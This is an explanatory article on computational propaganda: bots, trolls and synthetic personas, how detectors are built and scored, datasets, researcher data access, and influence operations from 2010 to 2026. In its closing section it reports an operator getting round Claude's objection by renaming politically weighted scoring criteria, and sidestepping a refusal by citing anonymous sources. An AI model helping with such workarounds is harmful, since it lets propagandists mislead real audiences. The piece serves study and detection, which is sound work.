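# Computational propaganda, from spam bots to mixed human and automated operations, and how it is detected

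## What is being looked for and how a test is scored

Computational propaganda is the use of algorithms, automation and human curation to spread manipulative political content on social media. This usual definition comes from Samuel Woolley and Philip Howard, who studied the subject at Oxford in the 2010s, and *Computational Propaganda Theory and Bot Detection System* (Pote, 2024) uses it too. Human curation matters for detection because a search that looks only for software will miss the person who picks the target, decides the message and often writes the posts.

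In *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection*, Da San Martino, Cresci and colleagues (2020) distinguish propaganda from disinformation, which is false and aims to harm. Propaganda may rest on accurate claims and may even serve a good end. So fact-checking will not settle whether an operation is under way. A thousand accounts can push an accurate news story while pretending not to know one another and lying about who they are and how many people care about it.

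An influence operation is an organised effort to sway a public while hiding who is behind it. Researchers who work with Twitter's data usually call this an "information operation". Meta uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for networks of accounts that work together under false identities. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) dates one of the first documented cases to 2012, on a South Korean platform. The best-known case is the work of Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company whose staff posed as Americans online around the 2016 presidential election.

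Four more terms describe who or what sits behind an account:

- A bot is an account that software mainly runs. An account that posts an alert whenever sensors pick up an earthquake is a bot, and a useful one.
- A troll is a person who posts under a false identity for pay or on orders. The Internet Research Agency's staff were trolls in this sense, which is narrower than the everyday one of anybody who picks fights online.
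- A cyborg account is one that software and a person run between them. Think of a campaigner who lets a program repost party messages all day, then logs in each evening to argue with the people who replied.
- A persona is the invented identity that an account presents: name, face, background, opinions and way of writing. The Twitter account @TEN_GOP passed for the voice of Tennessee Republicans, and Russians ran it.

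In practice these categories overlap. Samantha Bradshaw, then a researcher at Oxford, told First Draft, for *The not-so-simple science of social media ‘bots’*, that even academics in the field use different metrics to decide what counts as an automated account. Two teams can therefore report different numbers of bots in the same debate without either making a mistake.

### Four questions about one account

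An analyst who finds a suspicious account can ask whether it is automated, whether it is coordinated with others, whether its identity is false, and whether AI wrote its text. Each question needs separate evidence, but people often treat them as one. Platform rules have encouraged this. Twitter's definition of platform manipulation, quoted in *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025), put "multiple accounts, fake accounts, automation, and/or scripting" into a single clause, which makes sense for a rule because a platform may want to suspend accounts for any of these.

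@TEN_GOP seems to have been automated only at times. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) turned accounts' posts, reposts, replies and pauses into strings of symbols, and the string for @TEN_GOP switches between organic-looking stretches and repetitive ones. A test for automation could therefore give either result, depending on which weeks it covered. It is clearer that the account was coordinated with others, because the Internet Research Agency ran it as part of a larger set, and that its identity was false. AI did not write its text, since Twitter closed the account in 2017, years before the public had language models that could have done so.

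Other accounts give other combinations of answers. In the same study, @FoxNews shows the repetitive pattern of automated posting, but its owner is well known. According to First Draft, @steveemmensUKIP looked like a bot to researchers studying the Brexit referendum, but the British political campaigner it belonged to was running it himself. For the accounts in fox8, a network of 1,140 bots that used ChatGPT to write posts promoting cryptocurrency scams among other things, the answer to all four questions is yes. For a real supporter who posts, under her own name, a message that a campaign had AI write for her, the answers are no, yes, no and yes.

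This limits what any single tool can establish. A bot detector addresses only the first question, so a low bot score is no evidence that an account is honest about its identity. A positive result from a test for AI-written text leaves the other three questions open, since many ordinary people now have a model draft their posts.

### How a classifier learns

Most tools an analyst will encounter are classifiers. A classifier is a program that takes measurements of an account and assigns it a category, such as "bot" or "human", usually by first computing a score.

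To build a detector, developers first collect a labelled dataset, made up of accounts they believe they can already classify correctly. They turn each account into a list of numbers, called features, such as posts per day, account age, the ratio of followers to accounts followed, and the share of posts that contain links. A learning algorithm then searches for the combination of features that best reproduces the labels. Finally, the developers test the result on labelled accounts they kept out of the training and count the mistakes.

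Botometer, which Indiana University built for Twitter, is the most widely known example. It uses more than a thousand features covering an account's profile, contacts, timing, wording and sentiment. Pote describes its algorithm as a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree classifies the account through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the algorithm combines the results into a score between 0 and 1. Pote says an account scoring above 0.5 is probably a bot. Analysts can choose a higher cut-off, which flags fewer genuine people as bots but misses more bots.

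The labels are the weak point. In many datasets they come from people judging profiles, and people are not very good at this. Pote cites an experiment in which 656 participants judged 20 profiles and got 71% right. Da San Martino and colleagues say that human annotators largely fail to spot sophisticated bots and trolls. A classifier trained on such labels will reproduce the annotators' errors, and a test that uses the same labels will count those errors as correct.

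### Recall, false positive rate and precision

Suppose an analyst tests 100 accounts, of which 20 belong to an operation and 80 are genuine, and the test flags 24 of the 100.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation accounts | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Genuine accounts | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Recall is the share of operation accounts that the test catches, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of genuine accounts that it flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are part of the operation, here 16 of 24, or 67%.

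Readers often confuse the false positive rate with precision. The false positive rate is the share of genuine users that the test wrongly flags, while precision is the share of flagged accounts that really belong to the operation. In this example, one flagged account in three belongs to a genuine user, even though the false positive rate is 10%. Precision also falls when operation accounts are rarer, even if the test itself has not changed.

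Accuracy, the share of all accounts that a test classifies correctly, is not much use. The test above classifies 88 out of 100 accounts correctly, but a test that never flagged any account would still get 80 right.

Many papers give a single figure called F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). For the table, F1 is 0.73. F1 is handy for ranking methods, but it doesn't show which kind of error a method makes. Ariyarathne and colleagues took the fox8 network, mixed it with an equal number of genuine accounts, and ran a test that links accounts by the hashtags they share. Precision was 1.00 and recall 0.21, so every flag was correct but the test missed nearly four bots in five. The F1 of 0.34 makes the test look useless, though it might be the best one available for somebody who must avoid accusing real people.

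F1 can also overstate how well a test works. If half the accounts in a pool belong to an operation and half are genuine, a test that flags every account has a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1.00, which gives an F1 of 0.67. In the same study, where the two groups were equal in size, the hashtag test scored 0.67 on nine of the 32 state-linked campaigns, no better than flagging every account.

Botometer's fourth version looks much stronger, with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.91 in the same paper. The evaluators used cross-validation, in which they split the labelled accounts into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and rotated. This guards against a classifier that only memorises its training accounts, but it does not measure how well the classifier will do on kinds of accounts that nobody has labelled. To judge that, you have to look at what the datasets contain.

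### The labelled datasets, and what is missing from them

The Bot Repository is a public collection, hosted at Indiana University, of Twitter accounts that various research teams have labeled as bot or human. Ariyarathne and colleagues used 14 of its datasets, which contained 32,056 bots and 42,773 humans after some filtering. The labeling methods vary widely. Some bots declare themselves to be bots. Researchers bought others from vendors, or picked them by hand after Botometer users sent in feedback. Other datasets cover stock manipulation and networks of accounts that were active at suspiciously similar times. Some human labels rest on the assumption that celebrities and verified users are people.

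The mix of accounts behind these totals is uneven. One spam collection, pronbots-19, supplies 46% of the bots, and celebrities and verified accounts make up more than half of the humans. A classifier can do well on this mixture partly by learning to tell spam from famous people, which is a different problem from the one facing an analyst of political manipulation. Only 567 of the bots, under 2%, come from the two sets that researchers gathered around elections.

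For influence operations, the main source of data is Twitter's published archive of accounts that it had suspended and linked to states. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) counts more than 141 datasets from 21 countries, with every tweet that each account had posted since its creation. The archive contains no genuine accounts, so on its own it cannot be used to train a classifier or to score one, since a test must also measure how often genuine accounts are wrongly flagged.

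Seckin and colleagues supplied the missing control accounts for 26 campaigns. For every hashtag a campaign's accounts had used, they searched Twitter for other accounts that used it on the same date, then collected up to 100 of each account's posts from the days when the campaign was active. This produced about 303,000 control accounts and more than 13 million posts. These accounts are a much fairer comparison than celebrities because they were talking about the same things at the same time.

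It still has problems, most of which its makers set out themselves:

- The operation accounts come with their full histories, sometimes spanning years, while each control account comes with a short slice. A careless classifier may learn to recognise long records.
- A popular hashtag pulls in very active accounts, and some of these may be coordinated spammers. The dataset labels them genuine, so a detector that correctly catches a cryptocurrency spam ring will lose marks for it.
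- Operation accounts that used no hashtags have no proper match.
- The campaigns differ enormously in size. The Qatar set has 29 operation accounts against 19,481 controls, the Egypt and UAE set 240 against 370, and one Russian set contains five operation accounts in all.

Matching cannot fix the largest bias, which is that these datasets contain only accounts that somebody caught. Twitter's archive holds accounts that Twitter noticed and linked to an operation it attributed to a state. The Bot Repository holds accounts that announced themselves as bots, were for sale, or looked like bots to an annotator. A recall of 90% on such data means that the test finds 90% of the accounts that earlier methods had already found. The accounts that escaped are presumably harder to detect, so published recall is best read as an overestimate. Nobody can say by how much, because there is no list of the operations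 that went unnoticed. Some of their accounts may be among the controls, labeled "genuine".

The age of the data makes this worse. The operations in the Twitter archive ended by 2021 and the Bot Repository sets above date from 2020 or earlier, so all of them predate ChatGPT. A classifier that scores well on them has been tested only against operations whose text people wrote, copied or assembled from templates. The fox8 accounts are one of the few labelled exceptions, but they ran scams.

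### What an outside analyst can get in 2026

Replacing the old datasets has become difficult, mostly because the platforms have closed the routes researchers used to get data or started charging for them. In 2023 Twitter (now X) withdrew free academic access to its API (the interface programs use to request data), and in 2024 Meta shut CrowdTangle, a tool that let journalists and researchers follow how public posts spread on its platforms (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

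X still sells access, but in April it switched developers below the enterprise level to charges based on use, as Duong (2026) describes in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*. They had previously chosen between flat plans of $200 and $5,000. According to its price list, X now charges $0.005 for each post and $0.010 for each user profile. It caps these plans at 3 million post reads a month, and customers who want more need an Enterprise contract.

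Looking up 1,000 suspicious accounts and collecting 100 posts from each would cost about $510, which a newsroom or a small research group can afford. Collecting 13 million posts, the size of the control data that Seckin and colleagues assembled, would cost $65,000 at list price and take five billing months under the cap, so building new labelled datasets is mostly unaffordable.

Some data cannot be bought. Each tweet used to carry the name of the app that had posted it, and *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) used that field to find apps that several state-linked operations shared. X has since removed the field. Twitter's own archive of suspended accounts has also gone offline. The version with controls survives, but its makers replaced account names and web addresses with scrambled codes to protect privacy, so an analyst cannot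 check whether a link leads to a known propaganda site.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act also requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to give researchers data. These services face the Act's strictest duties. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways for researchers to get the data.

Under Article 40(12), a researcher applies directly to the platform for data that is already public, for instance through a library of public posts. Under Article 40(4), a researcher applies to a national regulator for vetted status and can then request data that the platform holds privately. The second route has stricter conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, request only what the project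 needs, and publish the results free of charge. Their research must also concern systemic risks in the EU, such as risks to elections. Researchers outside the EU can in principle apply, according to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*. A freelance journalist or an analyst at a private security firm cannot apply, at least not alone.

So far, researchers have gained less access to data than the law provides for. The vetted route opened on 29 October 2025. By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, the European Commission reported in *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The public-data route is older, and in its first year researchers encountered inconsistent forms, stalled requests and poor data.

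The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025, partly over researchers' access to public data. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to fix this and gave the company six months (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE*, 2026). That period ends in January 2027. X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the case, and the US government has applied to support X (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). An analyst planning a study of X this winter should not count on the European route to data.

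Britain has no settled arrangement of its own for giving researchers access to social media data. After a year's work, a taskforce concluded in September that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

The remaining source is what the platforms choose to publish about their own investigations. An index that Meta updated in December 2024 lists its reports on networks it had removed, going back to September 2017. With some of these reports, Meta has also released threat indicators, such as the web domains that a network used. The indicators are free and need no application. An analyst can search for the same domains on other platforms, where the operation may still be running, and add what they find to the list. Like the archives, though, the indicators come from networks that a platform had already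 found.

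## How operations worked from 2010 to 2022

The public record of influence operations on social media begins around 2010. By then Twitter was large enough to be worth manipulating, and it gave researchers a live sample of its posts, which they searched for odd patterns to find the early bot campaigns. Leaks, reporters and court cases exposed most of the known operations staffed by people, sometimes years later.

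### Amplification by bots

Before the January 2010 special election for a US Senate seat in Massachusetts, nine fake Twitter accounts sent 929 tweets in 138 minutes, all linking to a website that smeared one of the candidates. The operators addressed the tweets to people who had already shown an interest in the race, many of whom retweeted the link. Google then included tweets in its search results, so within hours the link was at the top of the results for the candidate's name. Eni Mustafaraj and Panagiotis Metaxas, computer scientists at Wellesley College, documented the case, and Ratkiewicz, Conover and colleagues (2011) retell it in *Detecting and Tracking Political Abuse in Social Media*.

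Ratkiewicz's team at Indiana University built a system called Truthy to look for similar campaigns before that year's midterm elections. It collected about 305 million tweets between 14 September and 27 October and kept some 600,000 about US politics. For each hashtag, link, username or phrase that was spreading, Truthy drew a network of who had retweeted or mentioned whom. When a topic spreads naturally, many people each pass it on a few times. In the orchestrated cases, the researchers often saw two accounts connected by a very large number of retweets.

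Most of the operations the researchers found were small and cheap. One user posted the same tweets from two accounts, more than 41,000 in all, which made a conservative hashtag look more widely used than it was. An anonymous account called @PeaceKaren_25 sent over 10,000 tweets in four months, nearly all of them supporting Republican candidates. A second account, @HopeMarie_25, wrote nothing of its own and retweeted everything the first one posted. In Delaware, about ten bots sent thousands of tweets with links to attacks on Chris Coons, the Democratic Senate candidate. The researchers traced most of these bots to the person who ran the linked website.

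The team also trained a classifier on 366 hand-sorted topics, 61 of them orchestrated. They reported an accuracy above 96% after balancing the two classes by resampling, which turned the 61 orchestrated topics into 171. Copies of the same topic could therefore end up in both the training and test data. Without resampling, the classifier caught 45 of the 61, a recall of 74%, and 11 of the 56 topics it flagged were legitimate.

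Ratkiewicz and colleagues suspected that they detected campaigns well partly because many of them had failed. A failed campaign leaves a few isolated accounts talking to each other, which is easy to recognise. The researchers wrote that once real users take up a message, its spread looks the same as that of any popular topic.

Bots run in support of governments appeared during the Arab Spring. In April 2011, Syrian protesters were using the hashtag #Syria to share news and video of the government's crackdown. A Syrian blogger writing for Global Voices (2011), an international network of bloggers, reported that new accounts, mostly without profile pictures, had begun insulting and threatening anyone who posted in favour of the protests. Users believed that Syrian intelligence agents were running these accounts by hand. Other accounts then flooded the hashtag with photographs of Syria, old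 football results and links to comedy sketches. The blogger identified at least seven accounts that looped a fixed set of tweets every two to five minutes.

The blogger also found one of these accounts listed as a success story on the website of a company that sold political campaign services. The company denied responsibility, according to *Syrian government intensifies crackdown on social media*, by the International Press Institute, a press freedom group. Twitter left the accounts up but stopped showing their tweets under the hashtag.

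A larger network was active on the same hashtag in 2012. Abokhodair, Yoo and McDonald (2016), in *Dissecting a Social Botnet*, noticed it while collecting tweets about the civil war, because the same clusters of users kept retweeting one another around major events. They picked 20 of the busiest accounts and found that 17 had gone silent at the same moment, about 6:30 a.m. UTC on 20 November 2012, when Twitter suspended them. All 17 had been retweeting a single bot that collected news. The researchers traced the retweets back in time and identified 130 accounts, although 15 of these may have belonged to real people who had retweeted the bots without realizing they were bots.

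The main bots averaged about 1,640 tweets a week. In the busiest week, the median was 5,733, or one tweet every 1.8 minutes around the clock. About half of their posts were retweets, 99% of them of other bots in the network. Abokhodair and colleagues read about a thousand of the botnet's original tweets and compared them with those of ordinary Arabic-speaking users. Only 12% of the bots' tweets gave an opinion, against 45% for ordinary users, and none described a personal experience of the war. Nearly a third were about Syria or other countries but not about the war, against 3% for ordinary users. The researchers think this was meant to draw attention away from the fighting.

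One botnet that tweeted about Syria ran for 35 weeks, even though its bots hardly tried to pass for people. It didn't persuade many people. It got 181 tweets into the weekly lists of the hundred most retweeted tweets on Syria, but accounts that seemed to belong to real people had retweeted only 15 of them.

### The traces they left

These campaigns left traces because their operators were saving labour. Writing takes time, so their accounts copied each other's text or repeated a fixed set of messages. Software posted on a timer, so posts appeared at even intervals, including through the night. When an operator triggered all the accounts at once, they produced a burst of posts like the one in Massachusetts. Most operators did not make believable profiles, because inventing a name, finding a photograph and writing a biography for each of a thousand accounts was too much work.

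*Computational Propaganda in Russia* (Sanovich, 2017) describes how obvious bots could be. Sanovich and colleagues at New York University collected more than 14 million tweets about Russian politics from 2014 and 2015. They found many accounts that posted only headlines, only pictures or only retweets, and had no biography, location or profile picture. To train a classifier, they labelled accounts by hand, counting one as a bot only if it could not plausibly belong to a person or a legitimate organisation. The classifier classed about 45% of accounts with more than ten tweets in the collection as bots. Because the labels covered only blatant cases, it probably missed subtler ones.

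Many of the bots active in the conflict with Ukraine had been created years before it. Sanovich thinks their owners had first used them in domestic politics. In *Bots and Computational Propaganda*, Woolley cites research that found the same bots in the elections of two countries. He also describes "sleeper" bots, which stay almost unused for years so that their accounts look established when the operators need them. An account's age is therefore weak evidence that its user is genuine.

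By the 2016 US presidential election, researchers could score accounts in bulk with Botometer. Ferrara's *Bots, elections, and social media* summarises his study with Alessandro Bessi. They collected 20.7 million tweets by 2.8 million accounts over five weeks that autumn and ran the 50,000 most active accounts through Botometer. It classified 7,183 as likely bots, which had sent 2.3 million tweets. People replied to bots much less than to other people, but retweeted both at about the same rate.

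Later papers, including *Hateful People or Hateful Bots?* (2019), cite Bessi and Ferrara for the estimate that bots produced about one-fifth of the election discussion on Twitter. The accounts flagged as bots sent about 18% of the tweets from the 50,000 tested accounts, but only 11% of all the tweets collected. The one-fifth estimate holds for the whole discussion only if bots were just as productive among the 2.7 million untested accounts. It also leaves out accounts that people ran by hand under false identities.

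### People paid to post

Observers had long suspected China's government of employing people, by some estimates as many as two million, to pose as ordinary citizens online. The Chinese called them the "50 cent party", after the fee they supposedly got for each post. Most outsiders assumed they argued the government's case.

King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, studied posts from a leaked archive of emails from the propaganda office of a district in Jiangxi province, to which commentators had reported their work. The posts mostly avoided controversy by changing the subject or praising the country and the Communist Party's revolutionary history. Scaling up from this material, the researchers estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year.

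They also looked at posts that Chinese users had publicly accused of being government work. The great majority of these argued for the government, so users had mostly been suspecting the wrong kind of post. The total of 448 million is much less certain than the finding about content, because it extends the records of one district to the whole country.

Russia's government used both trolls and bots during Dmitry Medvedev's presidency, from 2008 to 2012. Medvedev wanted the support of educated Russians, who read blogs and ignored state television. According to Sanovich, this was the first known large-scale use of pro-government bots and trolls in Russia. The trolls came largely from pro-Kremlin youth movements. They left diversionary comments on opposition blogs and wrote posts with elaborate evidence, some of it faked, because readers of Russian blogs expected proof. The bots handled the repetitive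 reposting, using tools from Russia's commercial spam and search optimisation industry. Part of the evidence for these operations comes from the leaked documents of a youth group's communications manager, who was preoccupied with getting posts to the top of the rankings on the blogging site LiveJournal, YouTube and the search engine Yandex.

When Vladimir Putin returned to the presidency in 2012, after large protests, the Russian government stopped trying to win over blog readers and tried to drown out its critics instead. Bots often replaced trolls because bots are easier to multiply.

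Before South Korea's presidential election of December 2012, officers of the National Intelligence Service, the country's secret service, posted under false identities in favour of the conservative candidate. A list of their Twitter accounts became public during court proceedings. Franziska Keller and colleagues used the list for *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (2020). They found that signs of coordination between the accounts distinguished them from ordinary users better than the features of individual accounts, which bot detectors of the time mostly relied on.

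### The Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency began as a domestic project, hiring people to write favourable comments on Russian blogs and websites. *Leaders or Followers?* (Balasubramanian, Bilgic and colleagues, 2022) dates its founding to shortly after Putin's election in 2012. In 2013 the agency was formally registered to the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. That year the reporter Alexandra Garmazhapova went undercover there and described the work in the newspaper *Novaya Gazeta*.

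Most Americans first heard of the agency in 2015, from an article by Adrian Chen in the *New York Times*. One of his sources, former employee Ludmila Savchuk, had worked 12-hour shifts, two days on and two days off. Every two shifts, she had to write five political posts, ten non-political posts, and 150 to 200 comments on colleagues' posts. The non-political posts helped make her invented bloggers look like ordinary people.

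According to the US indictment of February 2018, the Internet Research Agency employed hundreds of people, and by July 2016 more than 80 were working on the project aimed at Americans. Managers split them into day and night shifts so that their posts would appear at plausible hours in US time zones. A test that flags accounts for posting at odd hours for their supposed location would have missed their accounts.

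Reddit and Twitter did not publish the full lists of accounts until 2018. Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues studied both lists in *Who Let The Trolls Out?* (2018). Twitter's list contained 3,836 Russian accounts, which had sent about nine million tweets. Around 80% of the accounts were created before 2016. More than half of the tweets were in Russian and 36% in English, so the American campaign made up a minority of the output.

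Reddit listed 944 accounts, but the researchers found posts or comments by only 335 of them. They suspect that the agency used the rest to vote posts up or down. A method that examines what accounts write cannot detect an account that only votes. Balasubramanian and colleagues cite a finding that the agency's activity on Reddit often came about a week before related activity on Twitter. That would fit with trying out material on Reddit before using it on Twitter.

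The agency's accounts relied heavily on software at first, although it is known as a troll farm. Zannettou and colleagues found that the early tweets came almost entirely through twitterfeed, a service that automatically posted items from news feeds. Later the accounts used a wider range of apps, and Twitter's ordinary website became the most common. Many accounts posted for the last time in 2015, when the first campaign over Ukraine was winding down. The researchers suggest two explanations, both of which fit the data. The agency may have started with large bot networks and dropped them for more focused campaigns, or it may have needed better-trained staff to write for Americans.

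The agency's reach is easier to establish than its effect. Twitter notified about 1.4 million users that they had interacted with suspicious Russian-linked accounts. Balasubramanian and colleagues studied sudden rises in the use of particular words to see which group of users had started them. The agency's accounts were ahead of politicians, journalists and ordinary users in roughly 35% of cases on the election, but in fewer than 5% on military topics. Being early does not show that the agency caused a trend, since its staff may have been quick to spot it.

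### Many states, and firms for hire

In *The Global Disinformation Order*, Oxford researchers Bradshaw and Howard (2019) found organised manipulation by governments or political parties in 70 countries, up from 48 in 2018 and 28 in 2017. The 2020 edition put the number at 81.

The rise in these figures doesn't measure the growth of the practice very well. The team worked from news reports, existing research and expert consultations, so a country entered the list when somebody had written about it. Bradshaw and Howard say that reporters and researchers had become better at recognising manipulation, that the team's search terms had improved, and that many countries had shown signs of manipulation for a decade. The threshold was also low, since they counted politicians who had acquired fake followers, such as Mitt Romney in the United States, alongside states with thousands of full-time staff.

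In 25 of the 70 countries in the inventory, state bodies worked with private companies that sold manipulation as a service. The inventory lists contracts ranging from a few thousand dollars in Syria to $100 million in Israel. In Saudi Arabia, getting a hashtag to trend on Twitter cost about £150. Some governments trained others, and there is evidence that Russian operatives taught military officials in Myanmar how to use social media.

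Of the 70 countries in Bradshaw and Howard's study, 60 had fake accounts run by people and 50 had bots. In Vietnam and Tajikistan, the state also encouraged people to post propaganda from their real accounts. Bradshaw and Howard expected this to become more common as platforms removed more fake accounts.

### Paid influencers

Samuel Woolley began studying political bots in 2013. In 2020 his team at the University of Texas interviewed more than 80 political consultants, data brokers, marketing experts and party technology staff. Most were American, and a few worked in Brazil, India or Mexico. Woolley's *The evolution of computational propaganda* reports that many of them were paying people with small followings to spread partisan messages, including disinformation. The interviewees called people with fewer than 25,000 followers micro-influencers and those with fewer than 10,000 nano-influencers.

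The paid influencers were teachers, religious leaders, small business owners and young people hoping to become famous. Consultants valued them because their followers knew them and often lived in the same place, sometimes in a state that could decide the election. Many did not disclose that they were being paid. Campaigns also used apps through which supporters sent prepared text messages to friends and family. The supporter pressed a button to send each message, and the software automated the other steps.

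The consultants still used bots to make a topic look popular, partly in the hope that a platform's algorithms would then recommend it, but relied on people to change minds. Interviews with people who sell persuasion are good evidence of what they offer clients, but weaker evidence of how much they do or how well it works. One group told Woolley's team that it managed more than three million small influencers during the 2020 election, a claim that could also help it attract clients.

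Paid posting by real people is harder for analysts to detect than earlier methods, because the account and identity are genuine and the person may believe every word. The payment is hidden and, as Woolley points out, usually takes place outside the platform.

### Did bots really come first?

The history of these operations doesn't fit neatly into a progression from bots to trolls to mixtures of the two. In 2010 Zi Chu and colleagues were already sorting Twitter accounts into humans, bots and cyborgs, which mix human and automated activity. Russia's government divided the work between people and software before 2012, then shifted towards bots. On the hashtag #Syria, abusive accounts that users took to be human appeared before the looping bots.

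Part of the apparent progression comes from what researchers could detect. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) reviewed more than 230 detection methods published since 2010. The early ones mostly examined accounts one at a time and assumed that a bot would look clearly different from a person. Such methods find repetitive bots, which are the kind the early literature describes. Detectors that look for groups of accounts acting together appeared around 2012 and 2013, but new group detectors did not outnumber new single-account detectors until 2018.

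Exposing human-run operations depended on somebody talking or leaking. Newspapers reported on the Internet Research Agency in 2013, but outsiders could not study its accounts as a set until 2018. Cyborg accounts are even harder to identify, because it usually takes an insider or the platform's own records to show that a person and a program share an account. Bradshaw and Howard found cyborgs in only 11% of the countries they studied, which is probably an undercount because they relied heavily on news reports.

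Some of the apparent change in bots was real. In an experiment Cresci describes, hundreds of social media users tried to tell bots from genuine accounts, and they recognised 91% of the older bots but only 24% of the newer ones. Better detection cannot explain this gap, because the same people judged both kinds. The gap may overstate the change, since researchers had already caught the older bots used in such a test. Platforms had also removed 60% of the older bots but only 5% of the newer ones. By 2020 software could generate a convincing profile photograph, so a missing or stolen picture was becoming a less useful clue.

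An operation's purpose explains its methods better than its date does. Operators who wanted to bury a subject tended to use bots, as on #Syria in 2011 and 2012 and in Russia after Putin's return. Those who wanted to persuade relied on people, as Medvedev's supporters and the American consultants did. China is the exception, because its government employees did by hand the kind of distraction that operators elsewhere mostly left to software.

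## How people and AI share the work in operations since 2023

Before 2023, software could repeat a message as often as an operator liked, but a person usually had to write it. Language models made it possible to automate the writing as well. By mid-2023 the fox8 accounts were using ChatGPT to promote scams, and operations with political aims were starting to use models too.

In May 2024 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported on covert operations it had disrupted, none of which had relied on AI-generated material alone. Ben Nimmo, who investigates such operations for OpenAI, said the operators were mixing human and AI writing (Michigan Public, 2024). He said AI gave them more text and better translations but did not help them get that text to people in a credible way.

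By 2026, nearly every operation that got caught was using AI for something. Meta found generative AI in every influence network described in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which came out in August and mainly covers networks the company removed in the first half of the year. The uses ranged from profile pictures to automated production of text, images and video. The previous edition, the *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), singled out a Pakistani campaign for its wide use of AI, which suggests that such use was still unusual then.

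The August finding covers only the networks Meta chose to describe, and Meta doesn't always explain what the AI did. For example, its summary of a network run from France and Spain describes fake profiles, ads and Pages with local branding but doesn't mention AI. Knowing which jobs people do and which they leave to software is more useful to an analyst.

AI companies and social media platforms see different parts of these operations. Platforms see accounts and posts, usually once the material is circulating. AI companies can read what operators ask their models to do, sometimes before anything is published, but they can't see what happens to the material afterwards. Neither sees much of the planning that people do offline. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations that used its model, Claude.

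### Choosing what to say, and to whom

In the cases where outsiders can see how decisions were made, people chose the goals. One of Anthropic's nine cases centres on a Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. The operator chose the topics and talking points, which favoured Russia and attacked France, and had Claude turn them into briefings, scripts and posts. The output went to Radio Lengo Songo, a local station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner created in 2017, according to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. Because the operator kept reusing templates and standing instructions, Anthropic thinks most of the planning took place before anyone typed a prompt.

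Claude also did office work for this operation. It drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, wrote criteria for scoring the staff's articles, and recommended whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was politically weighted, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and carried on. Claude refused to name real people as militants, a label that could have led security forces to act against them. The operator then attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

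Other operators have used AI to plan their campaigns. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) describes how Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft their campaign doctrine. Anthropic found operations that stored such doctrine in files and loaded it, almost word for word, into hundreds of separate sessions with Claude. People working from the same files could produce matching material without knowing that the others existed. Similar texts from two accounts may therefore point to shared instructions even when investigators find no contact between the people behind them.

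AI has also helped operators choose their audience. An Istanbul technology company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, used Claude to build an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia. The platform combined census data, election results and millions of voter records to profile all 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty, the divisions the company had decided to exploit.

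Documents leaked from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describe a system that collects social media posts, builds profiles of individuals, and has a language model write messages to suit them, which fake accounts then post. The documents also mention profiles of 117 members of the US Congress. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University made the documents public in August 2025. GoLaxy denied running a bot network or profiling people psychologically. The documents are better evidence of what the company hoped to sell than of what it ran.

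### Building personas and getting accounts

In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two web domains and searched 968 X accounts belonging to a Russian bot farm. According to the department, an editor at the state broadcaster RT had organised the development of the farm's software from 2022, and an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, later led the group that used it. The operators used the two domains to create email addresses, which they then used to register accounts.

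The Meliorator software generated false identities in bulk. Its makers called each identity a "soul" and the automated actions it could perform "thoughts". Many of the accounts posed as Americans. People ran the system from a control panel, so one operator could manage many accounts without writing each biography or logging in to each account.

Meta's August report describes more elaborate personas. A Russian network that had set up a fake think tank also ran Instagram accounts for invented analysts, investigative journalists and former government employees. Each had an AI-generated profile photograph and appeared with the same face in AI-generated videos, talking to the camera. The network also used AI to produce biographies, research articles and graphics for these "full-stack synthetic personas", as Meta calls them. Only about 200 accounts followed the network's Instagram accounts.

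A second Russian network had more success with the same technique. Dialog, an organisation founded by Moscow's city government in 2019, ran the network to support the Strong Armenia party in Armenia's June 2026 parliamentary election. One of its likely AI-generated personas was Ani, 25, who supposedly split her time between Berlin and Yerevan and promised honest opinions about Armenia. The faces in the videos matched the profile photographs, and Meta says this consistency would once have taken a lot of manual work. About 10,400 accounts followed the network's Instagram accounts.

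Some false identities in 2026 used real people's photographs or accounts. An Iranian network aimed mainly at Nigeria and South Africa invented nurses, researchers and women's rights advocates. It used photographs of local people, overlaid with activist symbols, as their profile pictures and reserved AI for polished graphics. In another Iranian case, Anthropic found that operators had cloned a real activist's account and used the clone to hold live conversations with his contacts inside Iran.

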